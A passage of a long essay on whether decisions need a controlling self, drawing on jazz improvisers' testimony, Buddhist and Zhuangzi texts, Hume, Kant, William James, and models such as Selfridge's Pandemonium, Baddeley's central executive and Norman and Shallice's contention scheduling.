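# Agency without a Controlling Self: Distributed Decision, Flow and the Unity of the Person

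## What a controlling self is supposed to do, and what the alternative says

People ordinarily think they are in charge of what they do because they weigh the options and pick one, and the body follows. Many philosophers and psychologists agree that people make decisions but deny that a controller inside the person makes them. On their view, a decision results from many interacting processes, none of which controls the others. The debate bears on what a person is and whom to hold responsible.

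A jazz guitarist improvising a solo on a blues in A minor is a good test case. As Bergamin (2024) points out in *Habitually breaking habits*, the key leaves her perhaps five or six notes, and the tuning of the guitar and the conventions of the style further narrow their order, usually without her thinking about any of this. She plays several notes a second, fitting them to the chords and responding to the drummer. A listener would say that she chose the notes well, but if asked afterwards who chose them, she may say that nobody did.

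Some musicians do describe improvising this way. A violinist among the 38 professional improvisers Bergamin interviewed said that thinking is too slow for the action. *Do improvisers intend?* (Bjerstedt, 2024) gathered accounts from 48 expert jazz improvisers, including a pianist who described performing as letting go, "a state of no self". Others flatly disagreed: a trumpeter reported always knowing the next note about a tenth of a second ahead, and a saxophonist found the idea that the hands do the playing ridiculous. The bebop pianist Barry Harris, whom Bjerstedt quotes, could not tell whether he was leading his fingers or they were leading him. Most of this testimony came by email, in answer to a question that set hands against mind, and a number of the musicians disliked the choice. The testimony is decent evidence of how improvising seems to improvisers, but much weaker evidence of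 what produces the notes, since nobody can observe that from the inside at such a speed.

### The ordinary picture

Ismael, in *On Being Some-One*, begins with a common-sense distinction. A person chooses and initiates a walk across a room to pick up a newspaper, but has no control over sending white blood cells to a wound. Ismael then asks what this chooser is and where in the body anyone could find it.

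On the ordinary picture, a self surveys the options, chooses among them and commands the body. Descartes took this self to be indivisible and immaterial. Early cognitive psychologists wanted something that could be located in the head. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) recounts how they gave the self's work to a unitary controller that intervenes when lower systems need regulating. Such a controller is usually called a central executive, a single part of the mind or brain that chooses among actions and directs the other parts.

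The controlling self has several different jobs. It selects, so that the guitarist plays this note rather than another. It coordinates her two hands with each other and with the band. It resists temptation. Harris complained that his hands will play their favourite grooves if he isn't careful, so something has to stop them, much as something has to stop a dieter from reaching for the crisps. It also makes the action hers, in a way that her heartbeat is not. Finally, it answers for what she does, so if she plays over the singer, the singer will blame her and not her fingers. Ownership here means more than the sense of agency, which is the experience of being the one who brings about an action or its effects, because she might lack that experience and still owe the singer an apology.

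In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols drew on experiments with ordinary people to examine how they react to the usual view in cognitive science, that a mind consists of states and processes that interact under general rules to generate behaviour. They argue that people find this view disturbing and reason that, if minds worked like that, nobody would be morally responsible. Cossara (2012), replying to them in *Cognitive Science, Moral Responsibility and the Self*, reports their conclusion that this unease stems from basic features of how people conceive of the self, not from mere confusion. A deeply held belief in a controlling self could still be false, but anyone who rejects it needs to account for ownership and responsibility as well as selection.

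### Acting for a reason

Philosophers of action have mostly tried to say what an action is without mentioning an inner self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls one such account the standard conception. On this account, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, something is an action because it is intentional under some description. Suppose you intentionally turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Alerting him is still something you did, because the same event was intentional when described as turning on the light.

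The standard causal theory adds that, very roughly, the event is intentional because suitable mental states cause it in the right way. The guitarist wants the chorus to build, believes that climbing to the top of the neck will do it, and intends to climb. These states cause her hand to move up and make the movement reasonable from her point of view. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a matching desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now follow Michael Bratman and others in treating intentions as a distinct kind of state, which settles plans and then guides their execution.

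The theory depends heavily on the words "in the right way". She might intend to shock the audience with a wrong note, and the intention might make her so nervous that her finger slips and hits one. Her intention caused the movement she intended, but she did not play the note intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks it as the most serious problem for the theory.

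This theory explains action by desires, beliefs and intentions instead of a self that commands. Some philosophers complain that it leaves out the agent (whatever an action, intention or choice is rightly ascribed to). The theory does not settle how the brain organises control. A central executive might form the intentions, or they might arise from many processes at once.

The solo raises a different problem for the theory, because she has no time to form an intention for each note. A defender can reply, as in the burglar case, that one intention covers the whole chorus, so that a given note is intentional as part of building the solo but not as a flattened fifth. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't explain how that particular note was selected. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary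 kinds of agency. Fast skilled movement may well fall between the two.

### Who chooses for the chooser?

The guitarist Pat Metheny says he picks his notes by consulting a person inside him, a listener and fan of music. He plays a note, hears how it fits, asks the listener what it would like to hear next, and plays that. He described this in an interview that a guitar-teaching site reproduced as *Pat Metheny Discusses His Homunculus* (2022).

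This is excellent advice to students, but it has an obvious gap as an explanation of choice, because the listener has to choose too. The listener is a homunculus, literally a little man: an inner agent with the very ability that a theorist brought it in to explain. Explaining the listener's choice by a further homunculus raises the same question again, without end. But if something simpler can explain it, a choice can happen without an inner chooser, and Metheny's own choice might have had that simpler explanation all along.

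The best-known version of the regress concerns acts of will. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the doctrine that a bodily movement is voluntary when an inner act of willing, a volition, causes it. He asked whether the volition is itself voluntary. If a man cannot help willing to pull the trigger, Ryle argued, it would be absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. If his volition is voluntary, then by the same doctrine an earlier volition must have caused it, and another must have caused that one, "ad infinitum". A defender might answer that volitions cannot be either voluntary or involuntary. Ryle replied that they then presumably cannot be virtuous or wicked either, which would embarrass the moralists who rely on them.

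He also did not think it helped to replace volitions with ordinary choices between alternatives. Most voluntary actions do not follow any indecision. And people appraise choices too, so if a prior choice makes an act voluntary, a voluntary choice needs "a prior choice to choose", and so on.

The regress argument defeats any theory that explains choosing by positing an unexplained chooser, but not a theory whose central executive can be explained in simpler terms. A thermostat controls the heating of a whole house, and we can explain how it does so without positing another controller inside it. The regress argument alone therefore cannot show that brains lack a central executive, and anyone who claims this also needs evidence about brains and behaviour.

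Splitting the controller up does not automatically help either. Around the turn of this century, many psychologists set out to replace the single intelligent executive with many simple ones, each doing a small job such as switching between tasks, updating memory or inhibiting a response. Verbruggen and colleagues complain that these simple controllers often explain no more than the single executive did. For example, a psychologist who attributes a person's success at stopping an action to "response inhibition" has named the success without explaining it. Verbruggen and colleagues include some of their own earlier work in the criticism.

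### How the jobs might get done without it

The alternative to a central executive is distributed control, in which many parts regulate behaviour by interacting and no part directs all the others. To be a viable alternative, it has to do the same jobs as a central executive.

Verbruggen and colleagues offer a model of selection in which a person faces a packet of crisps and a carrot. The person detects each item once enough information about it has built up in the perceptual system to cross a threshold. Evidence for the possible actions then builds up in separate counters, one for eating the crisps and one for eating the carrot. The information is noisy, so the counters may climb faster on one occasion than on another. Whichever counter reaches its threshold first determines the action, so no further component has to compare the totals and select an action.

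On this model, resisting temptation means that the carrot wins the race. Rules held in memory, advance preparation and feedback from earlier outcomes can all adjust the race. A sceptic will rightly ask who does the adjusting, since a box labelled "monitoring" could easily contain a new homunculus. Verbruggen and colleagues try to answer this worry by giving each box its own mechanism, including learning from experience, so their proposal depends on how good those mechanisms are.

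Coordination does not always need a coordinator. Ismael gives the example of a crowd whose members respond to one another's movements until the crowd seems to have a mind of its own. The drummer Max Roach, quoted by Bjerstedt, described a solo similarly, saying that once the player has started, each phrase determines the next.

Ownership and responsibility are harder to explain, since a race between counters doesn't seem like something that could deserve blame. Ismael proposes that an activity counts as mine if it is available to my deliberation and I could bring it under deliberate control, even when I don't. The guitarist can decide to stop playing her favourite lick, but not to stop digesting her lunch. In Ryle's example, a boy ties a granny knot when he should have tied a reef knot. To decide whether he was at fault, people ask whether he knew how to tie a reef knot and whether anything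 prevented him, such as force, panic or numb fingers. They don't ask him to report an inner act of will. This seems right about how people assign blame in practice, although Knobe and Nichols' work suggests that the same people may expect an inner author behind the competence.

### Four claims

Writers who say that there is no self in control may have any of four different things in mind:

- The mechanism claim: no central executive produces decisions.
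- The experience claim: skilled action can occur without an experience of a self in control.
- The identity claim: there is no single enduring self over and above connected mental and bodily processes.
- The unit claim: the individual person is not always the right thing to ascribe intentions and choices to.

They often travel together, and evidence for one gets spent on another. Yet none of them entails the next.

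If the mechanism claim is true of every human brain, it is true both of Bjerstedt's trumpeter, who always knows the next note, and of a beginner who places each finger with effort. The experience claim could still be false, because people whose brains have no central executive might feel vividly in control whenever they do something skilled.

Suppose the experience claim is true, and the guitarist loses all awareness of herself for a whole chorus. Descartes could accept that she has lost reflective self-awareness, the awareness of oneself as an object of thought, because an indivisible soul might be so absorbed in the music that it doesn't think about itself. The soul would still exist, just as a cinema seat still exists when the person sitting in it forgets about it. So the experience claim can be true even if the identity claim is false.

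Finally, suppose the identity claim is true and the guitarist is nothing more than a long series of connected processes. She has promised a club that she will play on Friday. A club owner who accepts this account of her will still hold her to the promise, rather than a part of her body or her quartet. A person can be the right thing to hold to a promise without containing some further thing that made it. If that is true in every case, the unit claim is false.

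The unit claim does not depend on the identity claim either. In Ismael's jury example, the verdict belongs to the jury and not to any one juror, and this would still be true if every juror had an immortal soul.

### No controller, several controllers, and a manager who mostly stays out of it

The phrase "no one is in control" also does not distinguish between three ways of organising a system. Termite colonies and schools of fish have no controller. Each member responds to its neighbours, and an orderly pattern results. Ismael calls such systems self-organising, and includes the heartbeat and many of the processes behind balance and walking in the same category.

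A system with several controllers differs from a school of fish. Ismael describes the minds of many simpler animals as collections of nearly independent subsystems, each of which responds to its own class of stimuli and regulates its own set of behaviours. Nothing controls the whole animal. Harris's description of his hands as masters with an existence of their own fits this pattern better than it fits the school of fish.

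Supervision is the influence by which one process biases, starts or stops others without doing their work. Ismael contrasts a department manager who wants to be called only for the big decisions with a dictator who insists on making every decision herself. Bergamin's musicians are much like the manager. A sound artist steps out of the music to check how much time remains and what the other player is doing, then goes back to playing and forgets about it. A bassist decided to bring in a technically difficult sound, then deliberately thought about something else because he feared that attending to his hands would cause mistakes. A pianist spoke of letting the playing happen and not controlling it, but added that there was control at the same time. These two remarks are consistent as long as control doesn't require making every decision.

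The same care applies to flow, which is absorbed, skilled activity that feels effortless and in which people report losing awareness of themselves. Drexel University's *Your Brain in the Zone* describes creative flow in jazz improvisers as letting a specialised brain network work "with little or no conscious supervision". This description allows for some conscious supervision, and even a network that runs without any could still contain one or several controllers.

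Ismael herself thinks that people govern themselves. They pool what they know, weigh their appetites against their plans and reach a judgement for the whole, which sometimes guides what the parts do. But she locates this standpoint in the whole system, as a product of activity spread across the brain, rather than in an inner controller. She thinks a neuroscientist should no more expect to find it among the neurons than to meet a corporation walking the halls of its headquarters. Whether her view fits the mechanism claim depends on how the brain implements the weighing, which she leaves open. If one part of the brain settles the big decisions and the others carry them out, that part is a central executive for those decisions, however rarely it steps in. If many parts settle them together, the mechanism claim holds even for those decisions.

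## Before 1900: arguments that no inner controller exists

Ismael's warning against looking for a person among the neurons has a precedent in *The Questions of King Milinda*, a Buddhist dialogue about two thousand years old. The speakers are a monk called Nāgasena and a king whom historians identify with the Greek ruler Menander. Early on, the king considers the monk's parts one by one, including his brain, and cannot find him anywhere.

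### The chariot

Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?* reprints the exchange in T. W. Rhys Davids's 1890 translation. Nāgasena tells the king that people call him by that name, but that it does not stand for any permanent individual. The king is appalled and asks who, then, eats the food given to monks, who meditates, and who kills or steals. He objects that nobody would deserve merit or blame, and that a man who killed Nāgasena would not be a murderer.

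The king asks what the name stands for. Nāgasena denies that it is the hair, the kidneys or any other part of the body, or any of the five aggregates into which Buddhists analyse a person: bodily form, feelings, ideas, dispositions and consciousness. He also denies that it is all five together, or anything outside them. The king concludes that "Nāgasena" is an empty sound and that the monk has lied.

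Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there. He came in a chariot. Is the chariot the pole, then, or the axle, or the wheels? The king says no to each part, no to all of them together and no to anything outside them, so by his own reasoning he has lied too. He protests that "chariot" is just the name people use when a pole, an axle, wheels and the rest are present. Nāgasena replies that his own name works in the same way. The argument has four steps:

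1. If a name stands for an individual in its own right, that individual is one of the parts, all the parts together, or something apart from them.
2. A person is none of these.
3. So a person's name does not stand for any such individual.
4. The name still has a use, because people apply it to parts that occur together.

Nāgasena's weakest point is his denial that all the parts together are the chariot. A heap of poles and wheels could not have carried the king, but the same parts properly assembled surely are a chariot. This objection weakens his case only slightly, because an assembled chariot is still nothing more than its parts and their arrangement. He has a good argument for the identity claim.

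Nāgasena gives no argument for the mechanism claim. He compares a person to a chariot, but chariots have drivers. The Katha Upanishad, a Hindu scripture, makes the same comparison, with the intellect holding the reins and the self riding as the owner. Nāgasena leaves out the driver but never shows that no part does the driving. And since he still answers to his name, he gives the king no reason to blame a murder on anything smaller or larger than a person.

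Someone could also accept the argument and still feel like a self. Candrakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, doubted that refuting a permanent self would stop people identifying with an "I". According to *Candrakīrti on the Use and Misuse of the Chariot Argument*, he ironically called that idea brilliantly said.

### Walking without a walker

In his *Treasury of Metaphysics*, Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, gave a much fuller answer to the king's questions about who acts. *Moral Agency and the Paradox of Self-Interested Concern for the Future* (Hanner, 2018) sets out Vasubandhu's opening argument. People learn what exists by perceiving it or by inferring it. Nobody perceives a self separate from the aggregates or has a sound inference to one, so no such self exists.

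An opponent could defeat this argument by finding one thing that only a self would explain. People infer in the same way that sight needs a working faculty, because a blind man and a sighted man can face the same object and only one sees it. Vasubandhu therefore has to examine the candidates, such as memory, walking and the reward for past deeds.

Some of Vasubandhu's opponents were also Buddhists. They held that a person is real and depends on the aggregates as fire depends on fuel, but is neither the same as them nor different from them. Vasubandhu thought this was a self under another name. A commentator on his book quotes a verse in which sun and rain affect skin but not empty space. A self like skin would change and perish, while a self like space would have no effects and so couldn't act.

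One of these opponents argues that every action needs an agent. Walking needs someone who walks, such as Devadatta, and thinking is also an action, so it needs someone who thinks. In Stcherbatsky's free translation, *The Soul theory of the Buddhists* (1919), Vasubandhu replies that Devadatta is an unbroken series of momentary events, which people take for a single thing and name. His walking is the appearance of new events in new places. Similarly, on Vasubandhu's view, a series of flames burns in different places when people say that the light of a lamp moves across a room. People also say that a bell resounds, although the bell does nothing and each moment of sound produces the next.

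He then explains how an action comes about. A memory arouses an inclination, which sets the mind searching. A feeling of effort follows and releases the energy that moves the body. "What (on earth) has a Soul to do in all that?!" he asks. In his account, effort is one more event in the series, though many people would regard it as the self at work.

Vasubandhu also argues that adding a self would explain nothing. If an unchanging self produced thoughts alone, it would produce the same thought forever. His opponent answers that the self works with various changing forces. Vasubandhu replies that the forces then account for all the variety, and the self is like the spells a quack mutters over a patient whom ordinary medicine is curing. This is probably the best argument in the chapter, since it does not depend on anyone looking for a self and failing to find one.

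Vasubandhu's non-Buddhist opponents define an agent as something with the power to act independently. He denies that anything has this power, because the body and speech depend on thought, and thought depends on its own earlier causes. He still lets people call the chief cause of an action its agent. Hanner explains that Vasubandhu uses this idea of a chief cause to assign blame. Vasubandhu counts everything that fails to prevent a murder as a cause of it in a weak sense, but only the murderer supplies the chief cause, so no one else is guilty.

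This goes beyond the identity claim and bears on the mechanism claim, but does not establish it. Vasubandhu himself holds that thought directs the body. A thought can do this even if it has causes of its own, just as a thermostat controls a heater while responding to the room's temperature. His argument rules out a controller outside the chain of causes, but not a central executive within it.

Vasubandhu has more trouble explaining ownership. His opponent asks whose memory a memory is, and gives the example of Caitra, a man who owns a cow because he can use it as he wishes. Vasubandhu replies that a cause governs its effect, so the cause of a memory is its owner. Hanner thinks this changes the subject, because the opponent had in mind an owner who lasts and has many memories, whereas a momentary cause is gone as soon as it has produced its effect.

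The opponent also asks why people have a sense of "I" about their own bodies and not about other people's. Vasubandhu answers that this sense is causally connected only with its own series, and that it is a habit that has no beginning and rests on ignorance. Yet Hanner points out that a monk seems to need this habit. Vasubandhu says that people act in the hope that they themselves will be happy. A monk must therefore care about his own future to set out on a path whose goal includes giving up that kind of attachment. So even a convinced follower of Vasubandhu may go on experiencing himself as a self for years.

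### The cook and the ox

The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text whose oldest parts probably date from the fourth century BCE, remarks in its second chapter that something seems to control a person, though nobody can find a trace of it. It considers whether the joints and organs are all servants, in which case they could hardly govern one another, whether they take turns as ruler and subject, or whether there is a true ruler after all. It leaves the matter open, adding that failing to find the ruler has no bearing on whether it exists.

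The book's best-known story describes control in action. As Cook Ding cuts up an ox for Lord Wenhui, his hand, shoulder, foot and knee move together and the knife swishes in time, as if in a ceremonial dance. When the lord praises his skill, Ding replies that he loves the Dao, or Way, which goes beyond skill. As a beginner he saw only whole oxen, and after three years he no longer saw them whole. Now he meets the ox with his spirit and doesn't look with his eyes. He follows the natural structure of the carcass and guides the blade through the gaps, so that it never touches a tendon, let alone a big bone. An ordinary cook hacks, and needs a new knife every month. Ding has used the same knife on thousands of oxen over nineteen years, and it is still as sharp as new.

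He adds that he still comes to tangled places, and without this detail he might sound like an automaton. When he sees that the next part will be difficult, he takes great care and slows down. He moves the blade very slightly, and all at once the meat falls away like earth crumbling to the ground. He stands holding the knife, looks around with satisfaction, then wipes it and puts it away.

Ding notices a hard joint in time to change how he works, whereas a mindless routine would cut every joint at the same speed and eventually chip the blade. In some translations his gaze settles on the spot, but in the one that *The Unskilled Zhuangzi* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) quotes, his "seeing comes to a complete halt". In both versions he recognises the problem first and then restrains himself. This looks like supervision, with one process slowing another down when the work gets harder.

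Early Chinese writers usually held that the heart guides action deliberately. *Wandering the Way* (Fraser 2013) suggests that Ding's "spirit" is a different source of agency, and that his movements may seem to him to come straight from it, without prior thought or intention. Though only a character in a parable, Ding is a good early illustration of the experience claim. He is less useful for defending the mechanism claim, because a spirit that chose every cut would be as much a central executive as a heart that did.

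Scholars disagree about what the story recommends. In it, Lord Wenhui says he has learned how to nourish life. A. C. Graham, Philip Ivanhoe and many others take the lesson to be that people should respond to life as a skilled craftsman responds to his material. Schwitzgebel objects that the seven Inner Chapters, which most interpreters treat as the core of the book, contain at least as much criticism of skill as praise. In one of them, a weasel that excels at catching mice dies in a trap, while a huge yak that can't catch any comes to no harm. Schwitzgebel suggests that readers should perhaps imitate the knife, which lasts because it does as little as possible, though he admits this is not the most natural reading. *A Note Concerning the Relationship Between Butcher Ding and Nourishing Life* (Williams, 2023) documents many distinguished commentators who took the link between butchering and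 nourishing life seriously.

Fraser thinks the story is about freedom. People who live well in the *Zhuangzi* "wander", which means they have no fixed destination, stay calm when things change and find a way through whatever they meet. Ding's blade wanders through the gaps in the ox in this sense. Fraser gives special weight to the hard joints, because Ding's routine fails there and he has to find a new way through.

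Other scholars see a loss of self in the story. Sellmann (2019), in *Butcher Ding*, reads it as a metaphor for a kind of active meditation that leads to selfless and free action, with the neatly cut ox as a by-product. Bruya, in *China's radical philosophy of action, free will, and the self*, finds agency in the *Zhuangzi* without a reflective self that weighs options. *Can Skill Lead to Self-Transcendence in Zhuangzi?* (2025), however, questions the common view that skills like Ding's let people transcend the self and reach the Dao.

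The loss of self fits another passage better, in which a man leaning on his armrest says he has just lost himself. Ding, by contrast, remembers his training, compares himself favourably with other cooks and enjoys his success. He may well lose reflective self-awareness while he cuts and regain it when the ox falls apart. That would be enough for the experience claim but would not support the identity claim.

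Readers often connect Ding with *wuwei*, literally "non-doing", which Edward Slingerland interprets as effortless action. In the online discussion *Wuwei (無為)*, Fraser doubted that the term ever means this, and suggested it may have more to do with responding to things than with imposing one's intentions on them. Another participant noted that the phrase appears only two or three times in the Inner Chapters, and never in connection with Ding. Their caution seems justified, since Ding takes great care over a difficult joint. The philosopher David Velleman has also drawn on the *Zhuangzi*'s skill stories for his theory of action.

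### Hume looks for himself

David Hume reached a conclusion much like Vasubandhu's in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), apparently without knowing his work. Hume held that every genuine idea derives from an impression, meaning a vivid perception such as a sensation or an emotion. An idea of a self that stays the same throughout life would therefore need an equally constant impression. But pains, pleasures and passions come and go, and no impression lasts that long, so Hume concluded that people have no such idea.

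Hume supported this claim by observing his own mind. Whenever he examined what he called himself, he wrote, he stumbled on "some particular perception or other", such as heat, cold, love or hatred, and never found anything else. He concluded that a person is a "bundle or collection of different perceptions" in constant flux.

The *Zhuangzi* suggests a reply to Hume, that failing to find a ruler doesn't show that there isn't one. A self that does the looking might never appear among the things it looks at. Hume's theory of ideas gives him a better defence, because it implies that people who speak of an unchanging self don't know what they mean. Many philosophers now reject that theory, and anyone who does can treat his search as interesting but inconclusive.

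Hume argued that people believe they stay the same because their perceptions resemble one another through memory and cause one another, so the imagination moves easily along the series and takes it for one thing. He compared the mind to a commonwealth, which remains the same although its members die and are replaced by their descendants, and even its laws and constitution may change. The comparison suits the identity claim but fits the mechanism claim rather badly, since commonwealths have governments, and Hume includes "government and subordination" among the ties that unite the members.

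Hume came closer to the question of control in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). People are conscious of willing an arm to move and then of the arm moving. They are not conscious of the nerves and muscles that act in between, and most could not name them. Hume inferred that nobody can observe in themselves the power by which the will moves the body. If he is right, the feeling of being in control might still be accurate, but it is poor evidence of how that control works.

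In an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume confessed that his account of personal identity no longer satisfied him. He wrote that his hopes vanished when he tried to explain what unites successive perceptions in one consciousness. He could not give up the principle that distinct perceptions are distinct existences, or the principle that the mind never perceives a real connection between distinct existences. Commentators have puzzled over the passage ever since, because the two principles are consistent with each other.

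On one plausible reading, Hume saw that he could not explain what unites one person's perceptions into a single bundle. Resemblance and causation also hold between different people's perceptions, as when one person's shout causes another's alarm. He said that the difficulty would disappear if perceptions belonged to something simple, or if the mind perceived a real connection among them, but he still could find neither. Derek Parfit, who drew on both Hume and the Buddhists in the twentieth century, faced the same problem.

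### What Kant's argument yields

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), started from the unity that Hume could not explain. He argued that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, his word for perceptions and thoughts of every kind. If I could not think of a representation as mine, it would be nothing to me. To compare two representations, or to judge that one event followed another, I must also be able to think them together. If one person hears the first note of a tune and another the second, neither hears an interval. So thoughts that together make up experience of a world must be able to belong to one thinker. Kant called this the unity of apperception, meaning roughly the unity of self-consciousness.

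Kant requires people to be capable of thinking "I", but not to think it all the time. A guitarist who forgets herself for a whole chorus meets his condition if she could recognise the playing as hers. His argument is therefore compatible with the experience claim, as long as that claim concerns what people notice while they act.

Kant says that someone has to combine the representations, and he calls the combining an act of spontaneity. This need not bring back an inner controller, because combining perceptions into a thought is a different job from choosing what to do. Kant also assigned much of the combining to the imagination, which he described as a blind function of the soul of which people are seldom conscious, and which is therefore unlike a self surveying its options.

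Kant went further in the Paralogisms chapter, where he criticised philosophers who infer a simple, lasting soul from the unity of thought. They argued that if several beings each held one word of a verse, none would have the whole verse in mind, so whatever thinks must be a single simple thing. Kant replied that the concept of a thought allows that many substances might produce it together, just as the movement of a body is the combined movement of its parts. He also imagined a row of substances, each passing its states and its whole consciousness to the next, as colliding elastic balls pass on their motion. The last would remember all the earlier states as its own, although no single substance had lasted throughout.

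Kant's argument thus yields a formal unity, which specifies how thoughts must be connected but not what connects them. A thinker could meet this condition even if the identity claim and the mechanism claim were both true. But because of Kant's argument, defenders of those claims must explain how multiple processes produce thoughts that one thinker can have together. Kant believed in free will, though he argued for it from moral obligation and not from apperception.

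### The thought that inherits the others

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James looked for an inner controller before proposing to do without one. He thought most people feel an active centre inside them that welcomes or rejects other thoughts, makes efforts and issues the commands of the will. When he examined his own, he could make out mostly small bodily movements, chiefly in the head and throat. His eyeballs seemed to roll when he tried to remember something, and his throat closed when he hesitated. He allowed that there might also be some more obscure feeling, but much of what he had taken for a controlling self was apparently muscle tension.

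James explained the unity of thinking at a single moment without Hume's bundle or Kant's act of combination. He denied that a thought consists of separate ideas that something must tie together. Someone who thinks that the pack of cards is on the table, for example, has one undivided thought about several things. James held that the passing "thought is itself the thinker", and that psychologists need not look for another.

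James still had to explain how yesterday's thoughts can be mine. In his account, each thought is brief, and the next one knows it, among other things. When Peter and Paul wake up in the same bed, Peter remembers his own last thoughts with a "warmth and intimacy" that he cannot feel towards Paul's, which he can only imagine. The new thought accepts the warm ones as its own. Its predecessor had already accepted earlier thoughts in the same way, so the new thought inherits those too and passes them all on to its successor. James credited Kant with the comparison to a row of elastic balls, each passing its motion and its consciousness to the next.

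James compared a person's thoughts to a herd of cattle. Critics of the view that a person is only a series of thoughts insisted on a herdsman who owns and brands the cattle. James agreed that there must be an owner, but pointed out that it need not always be the same one, since a succession of herdsmen could each inherit the herd from the last. This improves on Vasubandhu's treatment of Caitra's cow by assigning a memory to the later thought that does the remembering, rather than to the memory's cause, which no longer exists. The later thought owns all the earlier ones for as long as it lasts.

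James held, however, that the present thought cannot take possession of itself, and that only the next thought can possess it. He could therefore explain why Hume failed to find a self. By the time anyone examines a thought, it has become an object for a later one, so anyone looking for the thinker of the moment always misses it.

Kant's example exposes a weakness in James's theory. The last ball would sincerely claim the first ball's history as its own, and a false memory can feel as warm as a true one. Warmth explains why people regard past thoughts as theirs, but something else, such as a continuous brain, has to make that belief true. With that addition, James's theory strongly supports the identity claim.

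James's theory of the thinker does not settle the mechanism claim, because a thought that lasts only a moment could still be in charge for that moment. He dealt with decisions separately, using the example of a person who lies in bed for an hour on a freezing morning, telling himself to get up. Usually the person gets up without a struggle. He starts thinking about something in the day ahead, forgets the cold, and suddenly finds that he has got up. James thought that the idea of an act leads to the act by itself unless a conflicting idea prevents it. But he also held that some decisions take a real effort of attention to keep a difficult idea in mind, and he believed psychologists could never establish whether prior causes fix the amount of that effort.

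## 1949 to 1991: models of decision without a central executive

James described how a person gets out of a cold bed without an inner command, but did not say what mechanism could produce such a decision. By the 1950s this had become a practical question, because engineers were trying to build machines that could classify and choose.

Ryle had prepared the way in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Besides the doctrine of volitions, he attacked the belief that an intelligent performance needs an intelligent plan behind it, for example that a chef must recite the recipe inwardly before cooking well. Planning can also be done well or badly, so each plan would need another behind it, and the same regress starts again. Ryle concluded that a skill is a set of dispositions, which people show by acting well in varied circumstances and correcting their mistakes. He had little interest in what goes on inside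 a person who has them.

Engineers could not stop at the regress objection, because a machine has to have parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later explained, in *Brainstorms* (1978), how to avoid the regress. A theory can safely include a homunculus if the theorist can replace it with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with stupider ones still, until every member does something a simple machine could do. The problem was then how the parts could together make a good choice that none of them could make alone.

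### Demons that shout

In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed an early design of this kind, a computer model for recognising patterns. He called its parts demons, after Milton's *Paradise Lost*. *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Oxford University Press) presents a simplified version that recognises letters. Each feature demon responds to one feature, such as an upright line or a curve. Each cognitive demon stands for a letter and shouts louder the more of its letter's features are present. A decision demon then announces the letter whose demon is loudest. Given an R, for example, the demons for P and R both respond to the upright and the loop, but R's demon shouts louder because it also responds to the slanting leg.

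Selfridge had the demons work in parallel partly because this made the model easier to improve. An engineer can alter one nearly independent part without disrupting the rest, which is much harder when the parts all affect one another.

The decision demon takes the place of a central executive, but it only has to find the loudest shout, which a simple circuit can do. The race between counters that Verbruggen and colleagues describe doesn't require even this comparison. Pandemonium therefore shows that a system can choose between alternatives without a part that understands them. It is much less informative about action, because it recognises letters but has no purpose of its own. Selfridge came to see this lack of purpose as the main gap in artificial intelligence. In 2006 he told Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, that the essence of control is purpose, and that people have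 "purposes all the way down and also all the way up".

### A name for what nobody had explained

Psychologists, meanwhile, were moving towards models with a controller. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed that the short-term store, which can hold a telephone number for a few seconds, also acts as an executive that coordinates learning and recall. Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, thought there was remarkably little evidence for this. Other researchers had studied a patient who could repeat only two digits but had no general trouble with learning or understanding. Baddeley (2012), in *Working Memory*, reports that one such patient worked as an efficient secretary and another ran a shop.

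Baddeley and Hitch tried to produce the same condition briefly in students by filling their short-term memory. In one experiment, twelve undergraduates judged whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" were true of a pair of letters. With nothing else to do, they took 2.79 seconds on average. Saying "the" repeatedly slowed them to 3.13 seconds, and repeatedly counting to six slowed them to 3.22. Repeating a random six-digit number slowed them to 4.27 seconds, and their error rate rose from 8.1 to 10.3 per cent. So a nearly full short-term store made reasoning take about 50 per cent longer but did not prevent it.

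Baddeley and Hitch therefore separated storage from control. They proposed one store for speech, another for visual and spatial material, and a central executive that directed attention and made decisions. For the next decade they mostly studied the speech store, which was easier to investigate. Baddeley recalls that he had nearly finished a book on the model before he noticed he had written nothing about the executive.

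Baddeley admits that the central executive was virtually a homunculus, but defends it as a marker for what still needed explaining. *Retiring the central executive* (Logie, 2016) repeats his harsher name for it, a "conceptual ragbag". The label is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for a discovery. The experiments show that reasoning and repeating digits draw on partly separate resources, but the results could have been the same if a dozen processes had shared control. The term's popularity in psychology is therefore not evidence against the mechanism claim.

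### Schemas in competition

Baddeley filled the gap in his book with a theory from Norman and Shallice's *Attention to Action*, first issued as a technical report in 1980. Its basic unit is the schema, a stored routine for a well-practised activity such as driving. When the schema for driving takes control, it activates the schemas for steering, braking and turning. Schemas also gain activation from the person's motives and from triggers in the surroundings, such as a red light for braking. Schemas that need the same limb or other resource inhibit one another. A schema whose activation passes a threshold controls what the person does, normally until it reaches its goal. Norman and Shallice call this process contention scheduling.

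Typing the word "very" shows why the inhibition has to be selective. The left index finger presses both V and R, so these two movements conflict. But the left middle finger can start towards E, and the right index finger towards Y, while the left index finger is still moving to V. If only conflicting movements inhibit each other, the fingers can coordinate without a timetable.

Norman and Shallice think habit is not enough when people plan, deal with something that has gone wrong, do something new, face danger or difficulty, or resist a strong habit or temptation. In these cases, people need a supervisory attentional system. This system can only raise or lower the activation of schemas, and contention scheduling still selects the action.

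### The wrong boots

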